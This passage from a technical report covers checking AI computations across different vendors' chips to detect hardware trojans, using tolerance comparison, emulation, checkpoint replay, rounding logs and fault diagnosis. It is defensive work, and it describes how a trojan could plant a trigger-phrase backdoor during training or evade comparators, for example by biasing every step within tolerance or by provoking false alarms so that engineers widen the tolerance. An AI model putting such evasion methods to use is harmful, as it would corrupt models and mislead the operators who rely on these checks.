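Checking AMD's results in the same way requires a model of AMD's arithmetic. Cankaya cites work by Xie and colleagues that describes the matrix circuits of AMD's MI200 and MI300 series in enough detail to reproduce their results. A complete emulator would also need AMD's approximations for exponentials and the order of addition in its kernels. Neither Cankaya nor Badash and colleagues cover TPUs. To check TPU results this way, Google would have to publish more about the chips' arithmetic, or researchers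 would have to work it out by testing.

### Exact matching or a tolerance

In the NASA report in which he doubted the value of mixing hardware, Butler also prefers exact-match voting to threshold voting. In an exact-match system, every working computer receives the same input and produces the same bits, so any difference means a fault. With threshold voting, engineers must choose a threshold to suit each kind of output. If it is too narrow, the system excludes healthy computers, and if it is too wide, the system misses faults. An equality test is also easier to prove correct.

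The argument is sound for random faults, but the usual way to get identical bits is to use identical processors. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that records which type of GPU produced an answer. If someone disputes the answer, a committee reruns the request on the same type of GPU. Each member votes on whether the new answer matches the original byte for byte, and the original stands if at least two-thirds vote that it does. This can expose a provider who secretly used a smaller model, but a trojan present in every H100 could alter both answers identically and pass the vote.

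Shashank notes that if engineers check a chip design against a copy containing the same mistake, such as a constant cut off after too few digits, the results match exactly but are still wrong. Comparing the design's results with an independent calculation, while allowing for small differences, can reveal the mistake. An approximate match between different chips is therefore better evidence against trojans than an exact match between identical ones.

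| Method | Type of match | Chips covered so far | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured tolerance | Approximate | Four NVIDIA GPUs | 0.3% more time, not counting the use of FP32 |
| More precision | Approximate, but closer | Two TPUs and three NVIDIA GPUs | About 50% more time |
| Same order, with matrix circuits | Exact | One type of chip at a time | Often under 10%, reported at up to 20% |
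| Same order, without matrix circuits | Exact | GPUs and ordinary processors | Possibly ten times slower for some calculations |
| Emulation | Exact | NVIDIA GPUs, checked on ordinary processors | 41–53 seconds per large matrix multiplication |

Emulation is the only method in the table that meets Butler's standard without changing how the first chip works or requiring a second chip of the same type. It is too slow to replace a tolerance, but the operator could use a tolerance for routine checks and emulate a small random sample of the accepted answers, which would expose frequent tampering that stays within the tolerance. Emulation could also determine whether rounding differences explain an alarm. For the smaller request in the earlier table, emulating the matrix multiplications for 3,000 alarms a day would occupy about 200 processors at the speed that Badash and colleagues measured.

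## Checking a training run on a second vendor's chips

Training is harder to check than a finished model's answers. A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips process a batch of examples, calculate the gradient (the direction in which each parameter should change to reduce the loss) and adjust the parameters slightly. Each step starts from the result of the previous one, so a rounding difference that would be harmless in a single answer can grow over the run.

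### Why two correct runs drift apart

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of identical image models on the same data in the same order, with all randomness removed, and changed one model in each pair. Changing a single parameter at the start of training led the two models to different solutions. The same change had much less effect once training was 0.5% complete. Halfway through, only a very large change, about 10% of the scale of the initial parameters, separated the models.

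A second vendor's chip makes tiny changes of this kind in every step. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) measured the effect for different types of NVIDIA GPU in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. With the same data order and random seed, the distance between the final parameters was 1.1 on average. This was less than 1% of the distance of 133.2 that resulted from changing the data order instead.

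Setting a limit just above the normal drift and treating anything larger as tampering is unreliable, as an experiment with faulty chips shows. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests because of silent data corruption, meaning wrong results that raise no error signal. It compared training the same language model on each faulty server and on a healthy one, using a compiler that made all healthy servers produce identical results.

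The parameters on most of the faulty servers drifted away from the healthy server's at similar rates, even though some servers made errors far more often than others. One server's parameters matched the healthy server's exactly for about 450 steps and then drifted away quickly. Ma and colleagues suggest that an error mainly pushes training onto a different path, and that the training task itself determines how fast the paths separate. The distance between two sets of final parameters is therefore a poor measure of the size of the error that caused it.

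### Two complete runs

The operator can still train the model twice, once on each vendor's chips, and compare how the two models behave. If the same work costs 1.4 times as much on the second vendor's chips, as in the earlier budget, the second run adds 140% to the cost of training.

The comparison has to allow for a lot of harmless disagreement. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a language model (trained it further) on mathematics questions. Models from most of the faulty servers gave different answers from the healthy server's model on 35% to 42% of the questions, though overall accuracy was similar. But when they shuffled the training data differently on the healthy server, the answers differed on 57% of the questions. A comparison that tolerated the variation caused by shuffling would have accepted all of these models.

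The training loss isn't a dependable warning either. During training from scratch, the loss on every faulty server was nearly identical to the loss on the healthy one. During fine-tuning, the loss jumped on some servers, but most of the jumps disappeared. On one server the jump came near the end, and the finished model answered no questions correctly on a reading test.

Two complete training runs, one on each vendor's chips, can reveal a trojan that ruins a model or changes its answers to many ordinary questions. They are much less likely to reveal a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase, because the operator would have to include that phrase in the test. But if a trojan in the first vendor's chips planted the backdoor during training, the second model should not contain it, so an operator who runs both models on important requests may see them disagree when a request contains the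 phrase.

### Replaying short segments

Replaying short pieces of the run avoids most of the drift, because both chips start each piece from the same saved state. *SciCheck* (2026) describes such a check for training in which one party verifies another's work. It can be adapted to two vendors' chips as follows:

1. The operator saves a checkpoint at regular intervals and stores a hash of each one, so that later changes would be noticeable.
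2. After the first chips have finished, the operator picks some of the segments between checkpoints at random.
3. The second vendor's chips load the checkpoint at the start of each segment and repeat its steps on the same batches of data.
4. The comparator measures how far apart the two end points are.

If *w* is the set of parameters at the start of a segment, *w*′ the recorded end and *ŵ* the end that the second chip reaches, the error is

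*e* = ‖*ŵ* − *w*′‖ / ‖*ŵ* − *w*‖

The double bars stand for the distance between two sets of parameters. The formula divides by the distance travelled because the parameters move much further in some parts of training than in others. To set the tolerance, the verifier in *SciCheck* replays segments of an honest run and multiplies the largest error by a safety margin. With two vendors, the calibration segments have to be trained on one vendor's chips and replayed on the other's.

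A checkpoint must contain more than the parameters. *ReplayAudit* (2026) also saves the optimizer's running averages of past gradients, the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the training data. Without these, even a correct chip would take different training steps from the original run.

Different chips can produce different random numbers from the same seed. Srivastava and colleagues found that PyTorch gave identical random numbers on five types of NVIDIA GPU only for lists of up to 40,960 numbers. As the lists grew longer, more of the GPU types gave different numbers. A second vendor's chips may well differ too, so it is safer to generate the numbers on a CPU and send them to both vendors' chips.

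The following example uses invented values for a model with 7 billion parameters.

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Length of the run | 100,000 steps |
| Checkpoint interval | 100 steps, giving 1,000 segments |
| Share replayed | 5%, or 50 segments |
| Largest error in calibration replays | 1% |
| Tolerance per segment, with a margin of three | 3% |
| Added computing cost | 5% × 1.4 = 7% |
| Size of one checkpoint, at 12 bytes per parameter | 84 gigabytes |
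| Storage for all checkpoints | 84 terabytes |

Suppose the parameters moved 2 units during a segment. If the second chip finished 0.01 units from the recorded end, the error would be 0.5% and the comparator would accept the segment. At 0.1 units, the error would be 5% and the comparator would reject it. Replaying training saves nothing per step, unlike replaying a language model's answer, because the original training run already processes all the tokens of a text in parallel.

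A longer interval between checkpoints would save storage but allow more drift within each segment, and so require a wider tolerance. The operator can also save storage by drawing the sample at the end of each day and deleting the other checkpoints. The overhead may be higher than 7% if the software has to repeat neighbouring steps. In one test of *ReplayAudit* with a 7-billion-parameter model, the software had replayed 34 steps to check eight randomly chosen ones when it stopped.

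Here too, sampling works best against a trojan that acts often. If the trojan corrupted 60 of the 1,000 segments badly enough to exceed the tolerance, checking 50 segments would have about a 96% chance of revealing it. The chance would fall to about 40% if it corrupted ten segments and to 5% if it corrupted only one. The second chip also starts from a checkpoint without verifying it, so a matching replay doesn't show that the earlier, unchecked segments were correct.

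A small error in a single step is likely to fall within the tolerance and go undetected. Ma and colleagues found that faulty servers changed the gradient by at most 5.1% of its size in any one step. If all 100 steps in a segment are about equally long, an error of that size is roughly 0.05% of the distance travelled when the steps all go in the same direction, or 0.5% when they go in random directions. Drift could enlarge the error, but both values start well below 3%.

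The operator can improve the odds of catching a trojan by adding suspicious steps to the random sample. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026) developed a quick test for parameter updates that look harmful and repeated the latest step whenever the test flagged one. This limited the damage from simulated intermittent faults in language models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. A trojan might repeat the same error on the same chip, so the operator should repeat flagged steps on the other vendor's hardware.

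The tolerance may also have to vary over the run. Results from Kwok and colleagues suggest that training runs on correct chips diverge fastest at the beginning. A single limit based on the largest difference between such runs would then be too loose for the rest of training. Fine-tuning needs its own calibration, because more initial training made some language models more sensitive to small changes.

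### Repeating part of every step

Large training jobs usually keep several copies of the model on different groups of chips. Each group calculates a gradient for its own part of the batch, and the groups then average their gradients. Ma and colleagues propose adding one "shadow" group, which repeats the work of a different group in each step and compares the two gradients. They recommend recomputation because checksums built into matrix multiplication, which take less computation, did not detect the faults reliably.

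If the shadow group used a second vendor's chips, this would become a check against trojans. With 100 ordinary groups, it would add about 1% to the computation, or 1.4% to the cost at the assumed price. Both groups start every comparison from the same parameters, so differences between them don't accumulate. If a trojan corrupted every group's gradient, every step's comparison would include a corrupted gradient, but if it corrupted a single group's gradient once, the check would have a 99% chance of missing it.

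The tolerance would have to be narrow. On about nine of the 15 faulty servers, the error never exceeded 1% of the gradient, so a comparator with a 1% tolerance would have missed those servers. The operator would first have to find out whether correct gradients from the two vendors differ by less than 1%.

A slow shadow group could also delay the whole job, since the other groups have to wait for the comparison before updating the parameters. The operator could instead let them continue and compare the gradients afterwards, but would then have to return to an earlier checkpoint if the gradients differed.

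### One job spread over several vendors

Several recent systems train one model on a mixture of vendors' chips, mainly to make use of whatever hardware is available. *HetCCL* (2026) is a communication library that connects NVIDIA GPUs with other vendors' accelerators. In a test with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each step took 7.6% longer on a pair of servers, one NVIDIA and one from another vendor, than on two NVIDIA servers.

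The AMD–NVIDIA system built by Hu and colleagues reached 98% of the all-NVIDIA speed with one model and 94.4% with the other. These figures presumably refer to throughput per GPU, since the mixed system had 16 GPUs and the baseline had eight. The training loss closely followed that of the single-vendor runs, but given the results from the faulty servers, this is weak evidence that every calculation was correct.

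Splitting a training run between two vendors' chips doesn't repeat any work. If each vendor's chips hold a full copy of the model and their gradients are averaged equally, each vendor contributes half of every update, so a trojan that changes one vendor's gradient by 2 units changes the average by 1 unit. This dilutes the attack but doesn't expose it, and the attacker can compensate by making the change larger.

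Splitting the model by layers, as Hu and colleagues did, doesn't even dilute the attack. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AMD GPUs processed 15 layers and the NVIDIA GPUs processed 17. A trojan in the AMD GPUs would affect those 15 layers in every step, and no NVIDIA chip would calculate them independently. Using both vendors this way gives two sets of suppliers a chance to corrupt the model.

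How a job is divided between vendors often depends on speed. Splitting by layers requires only simple transfers between vendors, whereas averaging gradients requires all the groups to exchange data. *MemX* (2026), a system that chooses the division automatically, estimates that a 32-layer model on only 16 GPUs has around 100 million possible configurations. An operator who wants security as well as speed would have to require that both vendors' chips hold the same layers. The job could then occasionally send the same examples to both and compare their gradients, as a shadow group does.

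### Logging the rounding decisions

Srivastava and colleagues avoided using a tolerance. They made different types of NVIDIA GPU produce exactly the same training run by recording how the first GPU rounded its results. They designed the method for customers who pay a company to train a model and want an independent auditor to check the work.

Both sides calculate in a 64-bit format (FP64) and round the output of every layer to a 32-bit one (FP32). Most differences between the GPUs affect only the extra digits, so rounding removes them. Values close to a rounding boundary can still round differently, so the first GPU records which way it rounded them and the auditor's GPU rounds the same way. If they were rounding to whole numbers, for example, and the first GPU calculated 2.4999, it would record "down", and the auditor's GPU would also round down to 2, even if it had calculated 2.5001.

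If the auditor's GPU copied every rounding decision, it would make new errors. Suppose the first GPU calculated 2.0001 and recorded "down", but the auditor's GPU calculated 1.9999. Copying "down" would then give 1 instead of 2. The first GPU therefore records "ignore" for values already close to a rounded number, and the auditor's GPU rounds those normally. Each log entry is "up", "down" or "ignore", so five entries fit into one byte.

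The researchers tested the A40, the Titan XP and the RTX 2080 Ti in all possible pairs. Both GPUs in each pair finished with identical parameters.

| | ResNet-50 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 23 million | 117 million |
| Task | Training an image classifier from scratch | Fine-tuning on Shakespeare |
| Compressed log per step | 96 megabytes | 20 megabytes |
| Extra time for the first run | 17% | 38% |
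| Extra time for the auditor's run | 29% | 69% |

The baseline for these times leaves out the rounding and the writing to disk. It is unclear whether the baseline uses FP64, which is much slower than the usual formats on many GPUs. If it does, the full slowdown compared with ordinary training could be larger.

If correct runs on both vendors' chips give identical results, the auditor only has to compare hashes. Each side arranges the hashes of its checkpoints in a tree. If the top hashes differ, the two sides compare branches down the tree to find the first checkpoint that does not match. For 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons.

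The main weakness is the storage the logs need, as Badash and colleagues later noted in *Hawkeye*, a paper on reproducing GPU arithmetic. The log for a single ResNet-50 step is slightly larger than the model. Over the whole run, which passed through 50,000 images 100 times in batches of 64, the logs would total about 7.5 terabytes. GPT-2's logs took about 39 kilobytes per token. At that rate, a run on a trillion tokens would produce 39 petabytes, and a larger model would need more per token.

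Almost all of this data is unnecessary. In a typical ResNet-50 step, the auditor's GPU had to correct only about 25 of roughly 456 million logged values. Srivastava and colleagues hope future work can predict which values will need correction. Another option is to keep only the checkpoints and recreate the log for the segments the auditor selects, since repeated runs on the same type of GPU gave identical results. The rerun would have to reproduce the original checkpoint exactly before the auditor relied on the recreated log.

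All three GPUs came from NVIDIA, and the method remains untested between vendors. The two chips' results must be close enough before rounding, and engineers would have to measure how close they are for every kind of layer. Many AI accelerators are designed for shorter formats and are poorly suited to FP64. Calculating in FP32 and rounding to BF16 might suit them better, but the experiments did not test this. They also did not test training spread over many chips, which large language models require.

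Emulating the first GPU would make the log unnecessary. However, Badash and colleagues leave other vendors and distributed training to future work, and Cankaya's emulator covers only models that have already been trained.

### Small biases that add up

A tolerance is more dangerous in training than in checking single answers, because an error small enough to pass the check can recur in every step. Random errors partly cancel, so their combined effect grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the effect of a bias grows in proportion to the number of steps because it is always in the same direction.

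Suppose rounding moves a model along a certain direction by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 unit per step, and a trojan adds a constant push of 0.05 units per step. The push would be too small to recognise in a single step. After 100,000 steps, the random part would typically total about 316 units, while the trojan's part would total 5,000. This calculation ignores how later steps react to earlier ones, which could strengthen or counteract the push.

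Accidental biases have already caused training to fail. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025) traces one failure to running flash attention, a widely used kernel, in BF16. The chip followed the normal rounding rule, but in certain sums the errors from rounding up were larger than those from rounding down. This left a small negative bias in the output, which accumulated until training became unstable.

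A trojan would need a subtler bias that changed the model's behaviour without disturbing the loss. None of the hardware trojans described in earlier sections attacked training, so it is unclear whether a small circuit could do this. The attacker would have to know which parameter changes produce the desired behaviour, and those changes may depend on how the run develops. Fine-tuning a published model might be an easier target, because the attacker can study the model's parameters in advance.

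As with single answers, the comparator can look for such a bias by averaging the signed differences. In the example, the trojan would move the model by 5 units in a 100-step segment, while the random part would have a standard deviation of 10. That shift would not stand out in a single replay. But the average over 50 replayed segments would have a random error of about 1.4 units, so a constant shift of 5 would be clear.

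Choosing which direction to test is difficult. A model with billions of parameters can change in billions of directions, and random differences in the others can hide a weak push in one. The operator can instead test the behaviours that matter most. For a model that assesses loans, the comparator could measure how strongly the recorded and replayed versions of each segment favour "approve" and average the differences across segments. This test could still miss a bias that affects only unmeasured behaviour.

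| Check | Would it show a small bias repeated in every step? |
|---|---|
| Distance between final parameters | No, because correct runs also drift apart |
| Training loss | Only if the bias disturbs training |
| Behaviour of two complete runs | Only if the change exceeds ordinary variation in the tests |
| Segment replay, size of each error | Not if the error stays within the tolerance |
| Segment replay, averaged with direction | Yes, for the behaviours tested, given enough segments |
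| Shadow gradients, averaged with direction | Yes, for the directions tested, and with far more comparisons |
| Rounding log | Mostly, because any change that survives rounding makes the hashes differ |

The rounding log still leaves a small gap. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest trainer could manipulate the rounding decisions near the boundaries, and that *n* such decisions allow 2^*n* different models. They think it unlikely that anyone could plant a chosen backdoor this way, because the data and all other settings remain fixed. An auditor can also count the corrections. A step that needed thousands of corrections instead of the usual 20 to 25, or whose corrections nearly always went in one direction, would deserve investigation.

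Two vendors' chips may round by different rules, so a consistent difference between their results doesn't prove that there is a trojan. The slow, high-precision check for always-on trojans can also help identify the cause, if the operator applies it to a few training steps.

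## Finding out why two chips disagree

When results from two vendors' chips differ by more than the tolerance, a trojan is one of the least likely explanations. Rounding differences occasionally exceed the tolerance, individual chips break, and software has bugs. To find the cause, the operator repeats the computation, changing one condition at a time, and then looks for the first operation that went wrong.

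### How many alarms to expect

Suppose the comparator checks ten million answers a day and wrongly rejects one in a million. That produces ten false alarms a day, or 3,650 a year. If each vendor has a 1% chance of being compromised, as assumed earlier, there is about a 2% chance that at least one of the two chips contains a trojan. If such a trojan corrupted one checked answer a year, we would expect 0.02 genuine alarms a year, and the chance that a given alarm came from a trojan would be about one in 180,000. Even if a trojan were certainly present and corrupted ten checked answers a year, only one alarm in 366 would be genuine.

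Diagnosis improves these odds. If it explained 999 of every 1,000 false alarms and never led anyone to dismiss a trojan as a false alarm, fewer than four false alarms a year would remain unexplained. In the first example, each unexplained alarm would then have about a one in 180 chance of coming from a trojan. That would justify a closer look but not an accusation. Several unexplained alarms involving the same chip model and the same unusual input feature would be much stronger evidence of a trojan.

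The false alarm rate may be higher than one in a million, because Yao and colleagues ran too few tests to rule out a much higher rate.

### Faulty chips in large clusters

Silent data corruption happens regularly in large training jobs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that silent data corruption and other numerical errors caused 37 of the 678 unexpected interruptions (5.5%) in a Meta training job that used about 32,000 GPUs. Engineers traced all 37 to seven servers, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million.

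The job had 2.3 interruptions of all kinds per 1,000 servers per day. If each server held eight GPUs, as is usual, the 678 interruptions occurred over about 74 days, and a numerical error stopped the job roughly every two days. Reported rates were lower for earlier jobs. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six interruptions to silent data corruption in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs, and Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Meta's six were 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). The newer job had twice as many GPUs and counted a broader category of errors, so its higher rate does not show that chips have become less reliable.

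Seven faulty servers out of about 4,000 is one in 570. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives a similar second-hand figure of one in 1,000 machines for Meta's fleet. All these figures leave out errors that nobody noticed. The true rate could be much higher, since Zhang and colleagues report that Meta's own screening of its AMD servers caught more than twice as much corruption as the vendor's tool.

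Meta has automated part of the diagnosis. Its software repeats a training step and compares checksums to find steps that don't give the same result twice. The GPUs in the server then compare results in pairs, and the software takes the server out of use if one GPU's results differ from all the others'. Salpekar's team also runs identical training on many servers and looks for servers whose checkpoints differ.

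Both methods compare chips of the same model, so an operator who used only these after a cross-vendor alarm might miss a shared trojan and wrongly conclude that the hardware was sound.

### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) shows that software faults can be harder to trace than broken chips. Three overlapping faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025, when Anthropic was running the model on chips from three vendors.

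| Fault | Main dates | Reported extent |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August to 4 September, with the fix complete on all platforms by 18 September | 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| A wrong setting on TPU servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | 25 August to 2 September | No share given |
| A bug in the TPU compiler sometimes removed the most likely token | Late August to 4 September for one model and 12 September for another | No share given |

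The first fault affected more requests after a routine change on 29 August to how the company distributed them across servers. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the period had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

The history of the compiler bug goes back to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later found that the compiler was running some steps in BF16 and others in FP32, so the steps could disagree about which token was most likely. In August 2025 they corrected this mismatch and removed the workaround. Removing it exposed a second bug, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes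 (the number of requests processed together) and model settings, this method returned completely wrong results.

The second bug was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after the faulty one, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic eventually replaced the fast method with an exact one.

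Anthropic's tests before and during release missed all three faults. The tests measured overall quality, and Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The symptoms also differed between platforms, so users' complaints looked like random variation.

Using chips from three vendors did not prevent any of this, because splitting requests between vendors is not a way of comparing their answers. Replaying a sample of TPU answers on an NVIDIA GPU would probably have exposed both TPU faults sooner, since the GPU would have given the odd tokens a low probability or given the missing token a higher one. It might not have exposed the first fault if it had copied the wrong server's settings.

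### Repeating the computation

An operator can test for the main causes in this order:

1. **Save the evidence.** Record the input, the output, the random seed, the time and the serial number of each chip. Keep the software versions and the other settings that Cankaya needs for an exact repeat, including the batch size at every pass.
2. **Check the comparison.** Run the comparator again on the saved results, and use hashes to confirm that both sides received the same input and parameters.
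3. **Repeat on the same chips.** Do this several times at a similar temperature and workload, because heat and heavy use make silent data corruption more likely, as Altenbernd and Wiesner note.
4. **Move to another chip of the same model.** Use a different server, in case the fault is in the host or memory.
5. **Change the software.** Try an earlier version, a different kernel or another compiler setting, one at a time.
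6. **Get an independent result.** Use a third vendor's chip or an emulator on an ordinary processor.

The operator should carry out steps 3 to 5 for both vendors, because either chip may be wrong. Leaving a suspect server switched on but disconnected from other work also helps, because restarting it might reset a trojan's counter or erase values that an attacker had loaded into the chip.

The results point to different causes:

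| Test | Rounding beyond the tolerance | Faulty chip | Configuration error or compiler bug | Trojan in the chip design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chip | Difference returns | Difference may come and go | Difference returns if all settings are the same | Difference returns if the input is the trigger |
| Another chip of the same model | Difference remains | Difference disappears | Difference remains | Difference remains |
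| Different software | Difference often changes | Difference may remain | Difference disappears once the faulty part is gone | Difference often remains |
| Other inputs | No clear pattern | Problems follow one chip | Problems follow certain sizes or settings | Problems follow inputs with the trigger |
| Third vendor's chip | Close to both results | Agrees with the healthy side | Agrees with the healthy side unless it shares the bug | Agrees with the clean side |
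| Emulation of the same compiled instructions | Matches the chip | Does not match | Matches the chip | Does not match |

No single observation is conclusive. A difference that disappears when the computation is repeated suggests a faulty chip, but Anthropic's compiler bug was also intermittent. Correct software can vary from run to run too. Cankaya found this in certain kernels for compressed models, because they added numbers in whatever order the threads finished. A trojan with a counter might also stay inactive during the repeat.

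Compiler bugs and trojans are the hardest to tell apart, because both affect every chip of the same model that runs the same software. Changing the software usually removes a compiler bug. It may also disable a trojan triggered by an exact sequence of operations, so a fault that disappears after an update is not necessarily a compiler bug.

Emulation can separate the two only if the emulator follows the instructions the compiler produced. If it runs a fresh translation of the original program, it will give the right answer in both cases, as ordinary processors did with Anthropic's code. The emulators by Cankaya and by Badash and colleagues reproduce the arithmetic of NVIDIA GPUs, but they don't run arbitrary compiled programs. An engineer would have to translate the disputed instructions by hand, which is realistic only for a short piece of code.

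If the instructions are correct and every chip of that model executes them wrongly, the fault is in the chip. It could still be an accidental design error, but such errors are more likely to depend on something that makes the arithmetic difficult, such as very large or very small numbers. A fault that appears only with a particular phrase or image pattern, and has no such explanation, would be much more suspicious.

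### Narrowing the difference to one operation

A pass through a language model involves thousands of operations, so engineers need a quick way to find the first faulty one. For a generated answer, they start with the first token the second chip rejected. They can then use the dispute procedure in TAO, a system by Yao and colleagues. The procedure repeatedly divides the model's list of operations and keeps the part where the results first differ.

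Suppose the first chip has saved the output of each of the 1,000 operations in a pass, and operation 618 is wrong. The second chip starts from the saved input and repeats the first 500. Its result matches the saved output of operation 500 within the tolerance, so the fault must come later. It then starts from that saved output and repeats the next 250, and continues halving the range until only operation 618 is left.

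| Check | Compare after operation | Result | Operations still suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | Agree | 501–1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | Differ | 501–750 |
| 3 | 625 | Differ | 501–625 |
| 4 | 562 | Agree | 563–625 |
| 5 | 593 | Agree | 594–625 |
| 6 | 609 | Agree | 610–625 |
| 7 | 617 | Agree | 618–625 |
| 8 | 621 | Differ | 618–621 |
| 9 | 619 | Differ | 618–619 |
| 10 | 618 | Differ | 618 |

Ten checks are enough because 2^10 is 1,024. Starting each check from the first chip's saved values also stops harmless rounding differences from building up across the whole model.

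If all operations took equally long, the work would add up to about one full pass (half a pass, plus a quarter, plus an eighth and so on). Yao and colleagues measured 0.39 to 1.24 passes, because some operations take much longer than others. Their models had 1,000 to 5,000 operations and needed 11 to 13 rounds. Dividing the list of operations into 12 parts each round, instead of two, reduced the rounds for one model from about 11 to three.

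TAO then tests the remaining operation against the worst-case rounding limit. If the result is within that limit, a committee repeats the operation and votes using the narrower measured tolerance. To find a trojan, the committee has to use different chip designs.

When two training runs disagree, *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) first finds the step at which they diverged and then the operation within that step. Each side saves hashes of its checkpoints at regular intervals, and a referee finds the first pair that differs. Both sides then rerun only the interval leading up to that pair, with more closely spaced checkpoints. This repeats until the referee has found the step. With 20 checkpoints per round, a run of 100,000 steps needs four rounds, and each side reruns about 5,300 steps.

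The referee then looks at how the two records of the first disputed operation differ:

- **Different operations:** one side ran the wrong program, and the referee can check this against the agreed model.
- **Different inputs:** one side used the wrong data or parameters, and the hashes show which.
- **Different outputs from the same operation and input:** the referee has to repeat the operation.

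An operator could use the same three cases for diagnosis. The first two point to software, configuration or corrupted data, while the third leaves the kernel and the chip as possible causes.

Verde needs bit-exact results because the hashes would otherwise diverge at the first harmless rounding difference. On an NVIDIA A100, its library for producing such results slowed a one-billion-parameter language model by 58% when generating answers and 67% in training. The tests covered only FP32 on NVIDIA GPUs, with one GPU on each side. For ordinary training on two vendors' chips, the operator would have to start both from the same checkpoint and compare their results within a tolerance. Verde also guarantees a correct result only if at least one side is honest, because the referee accepts one of the two results even when both are wrong.

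Neither system has narrowed down a disagreement between two vendors' chips. One likely difficulty is that compilers merge several operations into one kernel, and a GPU compiler and a TPU compiler may merge different operations. The search would then narrow the disagreement to a group of operations instead of a single one. Engineers could turn merging off, but this changes the software and might make the fault disappear, as happened at Anthropic when engineers used debugging tools.

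### Acting before the cause is known

The operator cannot tell which chip's answer is right until the cause is clear, because a fault in either chip would produce the same disagreement. The chip the operator has used for longer is no more likely to be right on this input. A result from a third system usually shows which answer is right, unless two of the three systems share the faulty software.

The operator should therefore withhold both answers, or get a new answer on which two unaffected systems agree. If the evidence points to one physical chip, removing its server is enough. If the problem occurs across a chip model or software version, the operator should move important work away from it and recheck earlier answers, starting with inputs similar to the one on which the chips disagreed. For a training run, this means stopping and returning to the last checkpoint that both vendors' chips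 support.

The operator may need the vendor's help to understand a chip fault, but someone at the vendor could be responsible for it. It is safer to save the evidence and have an independent laboratory reproduce the fault before asking the vendor.

With ten alarms a day, engineers may be tempted to widen the tolerance until the alarms stop, but this lets an attacker alter the computation more without being detected. In Yao and colleagues' simulated attacks on Qwen3-8B, tripling the tolerance let the attacker narrow the gap between the right and wrong tokens' scores by an average of 2.05 points instead of 0.77. That could raise a wrong token's chance from 50% to 89%, instead of to 68%. An attacker who controls a trojan could also cause small, harmless-looking alarms to encourage the operator to widen the tolerance.

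Some changes to the tolerance are legitimate. Yao and colleagues warn that new chips, kernels or software libraries can cause harmless disputes, and recommend approving and calibrating each configuration separately. The operator should widen the tolerance only for the operation and configuration where engineers have explained the difference. Before adopting the new value, the operator can check that the comparator still rejects saved examples of real faults. Removing a symptom without finding its whole cause is risky. Anthropic's workaround from December 2024 did this and hid the second compiler bug for about eight months.
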